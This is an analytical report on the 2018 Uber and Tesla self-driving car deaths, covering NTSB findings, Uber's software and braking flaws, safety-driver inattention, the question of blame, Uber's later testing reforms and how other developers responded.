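# How the first deaths involving self-driving cars changed industry safety practice, and what that suggests about a serious frontier AI incident

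## How self-driving cars were tested and regulated before March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was steering itself struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later, a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, after his car, which was steering itself on Autopilot, left its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the first death in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the second in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*.

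The first deaths involving self-driving cars can help show what companies change, and what they keep the same, after a new technology first does serious harm. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have now begun to have serious incidents of their own. To judge what the deaths changed, we need to know how companies tested self-driving cars beforehand and who could have stopped the testing.

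### Two kinds of system

Uber was developing an automated driving system, which is hardware and software meant to do all the driving on specified roads without constant human monitoring. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the human driver must keep watching the road. Tesla sold Autopilot to the public, whereas Uber's system was a prototype that its own employees operated.

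Engineers sort such systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Only the line between Levels 2 and 3 matters much here. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicles, adopted the scale in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 and drew that line by whether the human or the system has the main responsibility for monitoring the road. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, says that below the line you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals, and that above it you are not driving even if you are in the driver's seat. Autopilot is a Level 2 system. The NTSB described Uber's system as intended for Level 4, which means it would do all of the driving, but only in certain places and conditions.

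The level describes what a car is intended to do, so a car can be classed as Level 4 while it still needs somebody to watch it. The person at the wheel of Uber's Volvo therefore had much the same job as a Tesla owner using Autopilot. But Uber's operator had weeks of training, a supervisor and a camera pointed at the driver's seat, and the Tesla owner had none of these.

The public had trouble telling driver assistance from self-driving. Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot were all driver assistance systems, and the NTSB thought that such names could add to the confusion. It also pointed out that people commonly spoke of "self-driving" cars being on sale when, as late as 2019, nobody in the United States was selling one.

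### The safety driver and the problem of attention

Developers expect a prototype to make mistakes and test it to find them. A prototype self-driving car makes some of these mistakes on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part in the test. Companies therefore put an employee in the driver's seat to catch the car's mistakes. This employee is usually called a safety driver, though Uber used the term "vehicle operator".

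Uber trained its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, to watch both the road and the system, and to take control in an emergency. They also had to log anything unusual that the car or the traffic did. Training took at least three weeks. It began in the classroom, moved to a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, and ended with a week on local roads beside a mentor. Until the autumn of 2017, one person sat at the wheel and watched while another sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop.

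All this depends on the person at the wheel paying attention. At 45 mph, the highest speed at which Uber was then testing, a car travels 132 feet during a two-second glance away from the road. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and psychologists call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency. The NTSB cited evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People miss more failures when failures are rare, so as the software improves and makes fewer mistakes, the person at the wheel becomes more likely to miss each one.

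Training alone probably would not solve this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the monitoring for attention, as they do for an operator who has to watch the road and also log events. Overseeing a self-driving car for long stretches, often with nothing to do, is also tiring, as Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) noted in reporting later research by Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project.

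Google saw test drivers stop paying attention years before the Tempe crash. In 2013 it had employees test cars that could drive themselves on highways but needed a human to take over in difficult situations. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reported that Google's videos of the tests showed people sleeping, putting on makeup and handling their phones at up to 56 mph. Google had thought of the feature as a quick way to get to market, but within a couple of days of the napping incident it dropped the idea and decided to work only on cars that would never need a person to step in. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters the videos on 30 October 2017 and said of the drivers, "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness."

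Google drew its lesson about products for sale. The videos show how quickly ordinary people stop watching, which strengthens the case for the second person and the camera in test cars. But Google's volunteers were not professional test drivers with a colleague in the next seat, so the videos do not show that a well-run test with safety drivers must fail. Uber switched from two operators to one in September and October 2017, the same autumn that Krafcik showed the videos.

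### Who could do what

Three kinds of public body had a say over these cars, and none of them had clear charge of a test like Uber's.

NHTSA regulates the vehicle. It sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigates defects and can compel recalls, even where no standard covers the faulty part. It does not approve cars before they go on the road, since manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet the standards. In 2018 it had no standard for automated driving systems, or even for automatic emergency braking. A company could add its own sensors and computers to a Volvo that met every standard, and the car would still comply. NHTSA had said in 2016 that there was no specific federal legal barrier to selling a highly automated car, provided that it met the existing standards and had a conventional design.

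States regulate drivers and the use of the road. They license people, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. Some, including California, used these powers to require companies to get a permit before testing self-driving cars.

Congress made the NTSB responsible for investigating transport accidents, finding their probable cause and recommending changes, but the NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. It does not assign fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its influence depends on the quality of its findings and on whether anyone acts on them.

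Having states license drivers while a separate agency regulated vehicle equipment had worked well enough when every vehicle had a human driver. In a test car, the computer drives and the human supervises, and the NTSB observed that it may not be obvious which of them is in control, or whether they share control. If the software is the driver, it is unclear whether the states or the agency should judge its competence, and each could reasonably assume that the other was doing so. The safety driver's working conditions (how many people are in the car, how long a shift lasts, who checks the camera footage) went unregulated unless a state chose to address them.

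### Federal policy in 2016 and 2017

NHTSA's answer was guidance. In the 2016 policy it invited companies to send in a safety assessment letter on each automated system, and it said that it might make the letters mandatory later. A year on, it replaced that policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which was in force when the two crashes happened. The new document set out 12 "safety elements" for companies to consider:

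- system safety
- the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather a system is built for
- detection of objects and events, and the response to them
- fallback to a safe state, such as a stop out of traffic, when something fails
- validation methods
- the interface between human and machine
- cybersecurity
- protection of people in a crash
- the system's behaviour after a crash
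- data recording
- consumer education and training
- compliance with federal, state and local law

A company could then publish a voluntary safety self-assessment describing how it dealt with each. Nearly every change between the two versions loosened the request, though they look similar on a quick reading.

| | 2016 policy | 2017 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | 15 | 12; privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification dropped out |
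| Answers open to a company on each subject | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable, with an official's signature | Considered, or not applicable |
| Timing | At least four months before road tests of a new feature | No need to delay testing |
| Legal force | Voluntary, perhaps mandatory later | Voluntary, with no means of compelling anyone |
| Driver assistance at Level 2 | A separate safety assessment | Outside the guidance |

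The second row shows the most revealing change. Under the 2016 form, a company official might have had to sign a statement that a car did not meet the guidance. In 2017 that option disappeared, and a company needed only to acknowledge that it had considered the subject. The last row matters for the Mountain View crash because it shows that Autopilot was left outside the main federal document on automation.

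None of the 12 elements was about the safety driver. The closest was the element on the human-machine interface, in which NHTSA encouraged companies to consider "whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor a driver's engagement. *U.S. DOT Releases New Automated Driving Systems Guidance* (2017) announced the policy on 12 September 2017. On the same day, the NTSB adopted *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), which attributed a Tesla driver's death near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 partly to overreliance on automation.

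There was a case for light regulation. Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, wrote in the foreword that human error was the major factor in 94 percent of fatal crashes, so a rule that delayed a safer driver would also lead to more deaths. NHTSA added that the technology was changing fast and that there was no single standard for measuring it. It also wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state laws, and strongly encouraged states not to turn the guidance into legal requirements.

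The NTSB later agreed with part of this, accepting that a standard test of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be hard to devise. But it is much easier to check whether a company trains its safety drivers, watches them and has a plan for when the software fails, and the NTSB thought a framework for doing so was feasible. That seems right, since uncertainty about the technology was a reason to postpone performance standards but a rather poor one for not looking at how companies ran their tests.

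The voluntary system also produced little disclosure. NHTSA did not grade the self-assessments or publish any evaluation of them, and their level of detail varied widely. Sixteen companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report in November 2019, although California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with a safety driver as of January 2019. Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the Tempe death.

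### The race to launch

Companies had strong reasons to move fast. Waymo was ahead and publicized its lead. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes a ride on public roads in autumn 2015 by Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, with no test driver or police escort, and calls it the world's first of its kind. By October 2017, Waymo was carrying a growing number of passengers in a pilot service around Phoenix, and, according to Dave, Krafcik told reporters that expansion was getting "close".

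Uber set up its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, only in 2015. By March 2018 the division employed more than 1,000 people in five locations. Its Tempe centre had 40 test cars and 254 vehicle operators, and the fleet had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. In November 2017 Uber stopped giving rides in its test cars to concentrate on development. Uber told the NTSB that cutting the number of operators per car from two to one was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person. Both reasons may well be true, but the change also left one fewer person in each car to watch the road.

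Public measures of progress did little to discourage this. California required companies to report each year how often their systems disengaged, meaning that the human or the software ended automated driving. The NTSB relayed the criticism that a company can improve its figure by letting the software keep driving in situations where a more careful developer would have it hand control to the human.

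States also stood to gain from testing, since a test centre the size of Uber's meant several hundred jobs and a place in a new industry. A company that disliked one state's conditions could test in another. NHTSA also advised states to review their traffic laws for unnecessary barriers to testing. Arizona required very little. Under an executive order of August 2015, a company could test there without applying for permission, with or without a person in the car, as long as someone, inside or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary.

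On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor signed a second order. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state's transportation department a written statement that the cars met certain basic conditions. The department had no process for verifying these statements. Companies testing with a person in the car only had to obey existing laws. Uber's cars always had an operator inside, so Uber filed no statement.

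## The Uber crash in Tempe and how Uber changed its testing

Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe when the Uber car hit her at 9:58 p.m. There was no crosswalk there, and signs in the median directed pedestrians to one 380 feet north. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had travelled the same 11.2-mile loop more than 70 times.

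Uber's software detected Herzberg but misjudged where she was going. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Vasquez was looking down. The NTSB investigated for 20 months, and much of its report concerns decisions Uber made long before that evening.

### What the software did

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the system recorded no sensor failures during the trip. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her until the car hit her but failed to predict her path.

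The software based each prediction on an object's class and on its tracking history. The class supplied a goal, so that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would normally be expected to carry on along that lane. The history showed how the object had been moving. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it threw the history away and started again. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. The NTSB reconstructed what happened to Herzberg from the car's data:

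| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
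| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right the whole time. Each new class erased the evidence of it.

The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street. It could still have used a person's observed speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people cross in the middle of the block. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

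At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation became an emergency, which Uber defined as one requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very sudden increase in braking. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them.

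Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which a car brakes hard for no reason. The fear was reasonable enough. Since September 2016, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB did not report how many of these followed hard braking.

The car's programmed response after the one-second delay is harder to defend, because it braked least in the worst emergencies. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake up to those limits. If it could not, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently, since Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked only after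 it.

Volvo's own system had no such rule. The car's factory-fitted forward collision warning and automatic braking, which could recognise pedestrians, shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. These were real engineering problems, but Uber did not replace the Volvo features with anything equally strong.

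### How much time there was

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Its figures can be used to check this conclusion and to estimate how much the car could have done just before impact. The calculations below are this report's own and assume constant braking unless otherwise stated.

It would be unfair to time the driver's response from 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still finishing a long curve under an overpass, and drivers in a bend tend not to look outside their own lane. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, which would slow it by 29.6 feet per second every second.

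- Stopping distance: 65.7² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 73 feet.
- Distance left for noticing and reacting: 243 − 73 = 170 feet.
- Time left for noticing and reacting: 170 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 2.6 seconds.

The NTSB gave 1.9 seconds for the same margin. It seems to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact, which slightly understates the time the driver had, because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining ground. A driver who took two seconds to notice Herzberg and hit the brakes would have stopped about 39 feet short of her. According to Stilgoe (2020), in *Who's Driving Innovation?*, the Tempe police similarly calculated that Vasquez could have stopped with more than 40 feet to spare.

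Now take the car at 1.2 seconds, when the software recognised the emergency. It was doing 43.2 mph, and its recorded speeds put it about 73 feet from the point of impact. The result depends heavily on how quickly and how hard the brakes come on:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, including its limit on how fast braking could build up | Low to mid 30s |
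| Uber's maximum of 0.71 g, reached at once | About 18 mph |
| The car's full 0.92 g, after a lag of 0.2 seconds | About 14 mph |
| The car's full 0.92 g, reached at once | Stops about 5 feet short |

The last row is an ideal that no real brake achieves, but even with some lag, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have removed well over half of the impact speed. Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up did more harm here than its limit on how hard the car could brake. At the permitted rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and it had only 1.2 seconds.

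A slower car would also have given Herzberg more time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of her speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

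### The phone

Vasquez put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive. Records from a video service show that her account streamed a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The phone was out of the cabin camera's view, so the NTSB relied on those records and on the direction of her eyes. She was looking down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

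She told investigators instead that the phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log shows that it had displayed nothing that needed a response, and that nobody had touched it, for the previous 19 minutes.

On the first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where Herzberg later died. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time. That lap ended without incident, and nobody at Uber was watching her.

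### One operator and little supervision

Uber had removed layers of protection, so safety depended almost entirely on the person at the wheel, who had less help and more to do than before.

WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature based on interviews with Vasquez's colleagues, describes a programme under heavy pressure to log miles. Employees recalled that in 2017 company leaders told operators to "crush miles", and by the end of that year the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous". When Uber moved from two operators to one that autumn, some staff heard that the technology had improved and others that the company wanted more miles for its labour costs. Uber denied that cost was a factor. Barentine said that companies typically used a single operator only when their software was more mature,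 and that the trainers were "very uneasy" about the change.

The NTSB accepted Uber's argument that the new tablet made logging easier, but the person watching the road now had to look away, if only briefly, to log events. The second operator had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the first operator to do the job properly.

Two operators whom Uber fired for using their phones told WIRED that they would not have done so with a colleague in the next seat. Adam Caplinger took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster in the Tempe garage telling operators not to use their phones, lost his job for photographing a plane's trail. Both men have a reason to say that a colleague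 would have made a difference, but Caplinger's memory lapse is what one would expect from research on automation complacency.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and fired nine. The NTSB gave no monthly figures, so the count does not show whether phone use rose after the change to one operator. The count is also surely too low, because managers seldom looked at the cabin camera recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

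Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager but had no background in safety. The division had no safety plan setting out who should assess which risks, and no proper policy on fatigue. Some of the rules it did have went largely unenforced. Uber required drug tests before hiring, at random and after crashes, yet it never tested Vasquez, even on the night of the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found that impairment played no part in the crash, but it took the missing tests as evidence of how the company treated its own rules.

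On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to warn them about safety in the car division. According to WIRED, he complained that some of the division's operators seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. He asked for a second operator in every car and a much smaller fleet. Uber made both changes within the year.

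The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk in daily work. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident" and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

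### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March 2018, the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later, and in May the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez. It carried out an internal review and commissioned an outside one. On 20 December 2018, it resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh under very different rules.

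| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads and speed | Routes in several cities; up to 45 mph in Tempe | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, up to 25 mph |
| Crew | One operator, who watched the road and logged events | Two: one only watches, the other logs events and acts as a second observer |
| Checks on attention | Cabin video that managers rarely reviewed | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds' inattention and alerts a supervisor |
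| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 at most | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | A one-second delay, then hard braking only if it would prevent the crash | No delay, and hard braking even if it would only soften the crash |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No crossing goal, and history lost with each change of class | A possible crossing goal, and history kept |
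| Responsibility for safety | The head of operations | A separate department, independent of the development and testing teams |
| Power to stop testing | No formal route for employees to ask | Any employee can report a concern and ask for testing to stop |

Some of these changes needed no new technology. Uber had used two operators until a few months before the crash, and it already had cameras in the cabins. But the new camera works during the drive. When Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds, a chime would have sounded within seconds and her supervisor would have received a report, whereas under the old arrangement a manager might have discovered the glance days later, if at all. Uber also retrained its operators, whom it now called mission specialists, and had them acknowledge the phone policy individually. The camera and the second operator probably helped more than the extra training,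 because research on complacency suggests that practice does not cure it.

The lower speed was a simple and powerful protection because the Volvo needs about 23 feet to stop under full braking at 25 mph, compared with 73 feet at 44.8 mph (author's arithmetic, using the same 0.92 g).

Restoring Volvo's braking took more work. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed on which system should take priority when. Within nine months of the crash, their engineers had solved the problem that had led Uber to switch the braking off. Uber might have learned earlier that the problem was solvable if someone had been responsible for asking what the car would lose without Volvo's braking.

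Uber's new braking rules would have helped in Tempe even if the software had still recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Besides ending the braking delay, the company quadrupled how quickly braking could build up. If maximum braking had stayed at 0.71 g, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph (author's arithmetic), with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact. Uber phased out the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it had shown this only at 25 mph, and the delay was also meant to prevent violent manoeuvres at higher speeds.

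Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 290 feet, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before that moment and did not hit her. The NTSB reported this result without running its own simulation. The result shows that Uber had fixed the fault that killed Herzberg, but it is much weaker evidence of how the car would handle an unfamiliar situation, because Uber's engineers had spent months studying this one. The evidence for Volvo's braking is stronger because an outside centre tested it with a real car.

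The slowest change was to the organisation. Uber hired a head of safety with long experience in the field, and an aviation safety specialist to run operational safety. They began to build a safety management system, a formal, organisation-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Airlines have used such systems for years. The version the NTSB recommended has four parts: a safety policy, risk management, safety assurance (continual checks on whether existing controls work), and training and communication. In May 2019 Uber said it would need four to five years to put the system fully in place.

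The NTSB thought that these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, and its only recommendation to Uber was to finish the safety management system. This makes sense because a second operator deals with one known weakness, whereas a working safety system should have caught the decision to remove that operator. It should also have revealed the combined risk of separate decisions (the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system, the lone operator), each of which relied on somebody or something else to catch a mistake.

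At the November 2019 hearing, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt praised Uber for embracing the lessons of the crash. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reports that he then asked other developers whether they were building safety management systems too, and told them, "You do not have to have the crash first."

His praise was deserved, but Uber was then still confined to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and its testing was safer partly because it did so little. Testing there could not show whether the new department could have resisted another push to drive more miles.

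### Who took the blame

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told a local newspaper that the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows". She also told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

The dashcam video made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which seemed to support the safety driver's account. But when police drove the same car slowly along the road four nights later, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague standing in Herzberg's position from 637 feet away.

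Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the question of charges to another county because its prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, wrote in a one-page letter that she found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

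In September 2020 Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty on 28 July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* describes the offence as an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. She was the only person to face criminal charges over the death, and her plea came more than five years after the crash.

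Before prosecutors charged anyone, Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, had described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened.

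Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level the operators needed to know, and managers had tolerated a faulty filter for weeks. Elish argues that blame settles on the last person to touch the controls, and that news coverage in the first days helps keep it there. The police chief's remarks in Tempe fit this pattern well.

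Vasquez fits Elish's concept less well than the reactor operators do. The operators were trying to do their job with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez needed only to look through the windscreen and could have taken control at once by touching the brake or the wheel. Elish was also relying on the NTSB's preliminary report from 2018, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at Uber's tablet or at her phone.

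There is a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. Automation complacency may explain why an operator's gaze wanders, but Vasquez decided to start a television programme before the car had left the garage. She had been trained and knew the rule, and there was a poster about it in her workplace. Other people on the road depended on her and had not agreed to the testing. If the law excused operators whenever their task was dull, a company could put a person in the seat and nobody would be answerable for what that person did.

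The *Arizona State Law Journal* raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to an alarm that came 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road, and doing so would have given her more than two seconds to respond.

Uber's share of the responsibility remains unsettled. By March 2018 the company had caught 18 operators using their phones, cut the crew to one operator per car, and rarely checked the camera footage. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, but it also named an operator's failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash. These statements are compatible because the NTSB's finding of probable cause is not a verdict of guilt, though readers and headline writers can easily miss the distinction. With hundreds of operators driving alone on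 repetitive loops, Uber was very likely to have one looking at a phone when the software failed. Vasquez could have avoided being that operator, but Uber could also have made such a lapse less dangerous.

Stilgoe writes that the police looked at "proximate causes", the mistakes that Herzberg and Vasquez made just before the collision. He adds more distant choices, above all Uber's choice to test quickly and cheaply because it believed it was in a race. He also points out that Herzberg did not know she was part of an experiment. He proposes a political remedy, which University of Vienna's *Let us take over!* (2020), a review of his book, summarises as giving governments and the public a larger part in steering new technology.

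His account explains the crash better than the criminal case does, but it would be hard to use in court. A prosecutor has to connect a particular defendant to a particular offence, and many people made the decisions about staffing, braking and speed over many months. Polk may have cleared the company for reasons like these, but she did not publish her reasons, so it is unclear whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law had no good way to deal with such decisions.

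Uber's reforms suggest that its testing program is a more useful explanation for the crash than Vasquez's conduct alone. If her conduct had been the whole problem, the company could have replaced her and tightened its hiring, but it changed the crew, the cameras, the brakes and the chain of command.

Uber sold the division before completing the work. In December 2020, about two years after its cars had returned to the road in Pittsburgh, it agreed to sell the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The earliest date Uber had given for finishing its safety management system was still more than two years away.

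## Safety drivers and testing standards across the industry

Uber rebuilt its testing after one of its cars killed someone. Other developers could learn from the death without knowing exactly why Uber's software failed, because each could quickly check how many people sat in its own test cars and whether anyone watched the cabin videos. Most kept their test cars on the road, and the lessons took between 18 months and three years to appear in written standards.

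### Who stopped and who carried on

Toyota halted US road tests of Chauffeur, its system meant to do all the driving, within three days of the crash. It had been testing the system in Michigan and California. According to The Japan Times (2018), a spokesman said that the crash "may have an emotional effect on our test drivers" and that Toyota could not speculate about the cause. The company called the pause temporary but gave no end date.

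AnandTech's *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* reports that Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, paused its self-driving tests a day or two after news of the crash broke. The public only heard about the pause the following week. Nvidia said it was pausing "to learn from the Uber incident", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia suspends self-driving car tests*. It kept its manually driven cars on the road to collect data and set no date for resuming the tests.

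In October 2018 Nvidia published a voluntary safety report. In the company's post announcing it, *Safety Is What Drives Us*, Danny Shapiro wrote that drivers and co-pilots had to complete rigorous training before operating its cars. But the report had few details about road testing and no current figures for miles driven, according to FenderBender's *Nvidia Releases Safety Report to NHTSA* (2018). Outsiders could not tell from the report what Nvidia had learned from the incident or whether the training was new.

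The city of Boston asked two start-ups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to stop testing on its streets, and cleared them both just over a week later. Boston 25 News' *Self-driving cars back on the streets in Boston's Seaport* describes the review as a check that the companies were meeting the city's existing requirements, which included emergency braking on every car and a competent driver. CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston* reported these requirements as "still in place", so the pause seems to have produced no new rule. The check was still worth making, since Uber had switched off its Volvos' own emergency braking. About three months later Boston let nuTonomy test across the whole city, and Smart Cities Dive reports that each car would carry a safety driver and a second person to monitor its systems.

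Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Waymo kept testing after the Uber crash, according to Automotive Fleet's *Arizona Halts Uber's Autonomous Testing* (2018). BMW said the crash would not affect its project, according to AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018). An executive at Lyft, nuTonomy's partner, said in Cheddar's *Lyft is full speed ahead with self-driving* that Lyft had "no plans to slow down". Ford said it would decide whether to change its approach when it had more facts. Waiting was sensible for the software, but Ford could have checked on its safety drivers straight away.

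In a 2016 interview, Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, had given an argument for carrying on despite deaths. Quartz's *Despite Uber’s fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests* reprinted it after the crash. Human drivers were killing about 100 people a day in the United States, he said, and self-driving cars would sharply reduce that number, though they would sometimes kill people too. If the public rejected the technology over those deaths, it would lose the larger benefit. This argument supports developing self-driving cars, but it is a weak reason to refuse a pause of a week or two. No developer was that close to replacing human drivers, and a short check of crews and brakes would have delayed their work very little.

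Some companies responded to the crash by defending their technology. Six days afterward, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told car dealers that its software "would be able to handle situations like that one", the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Consumer Reports answered in a petition page, *Tell Uber and Waymo*, that neither company had proved its cars safe. Mobileye, which makes collision-avoidance systems, tested its software on the dashcam video, played on a television monitor, and the software detected Herzberg about one second before impact. The video was much darker than the road, so the software might have done better in a real car, but one second would not have been enough to stop at that speed. Mobileye's chief executive also called for a formal way of validating such systems, which was more useful than the demonstration.

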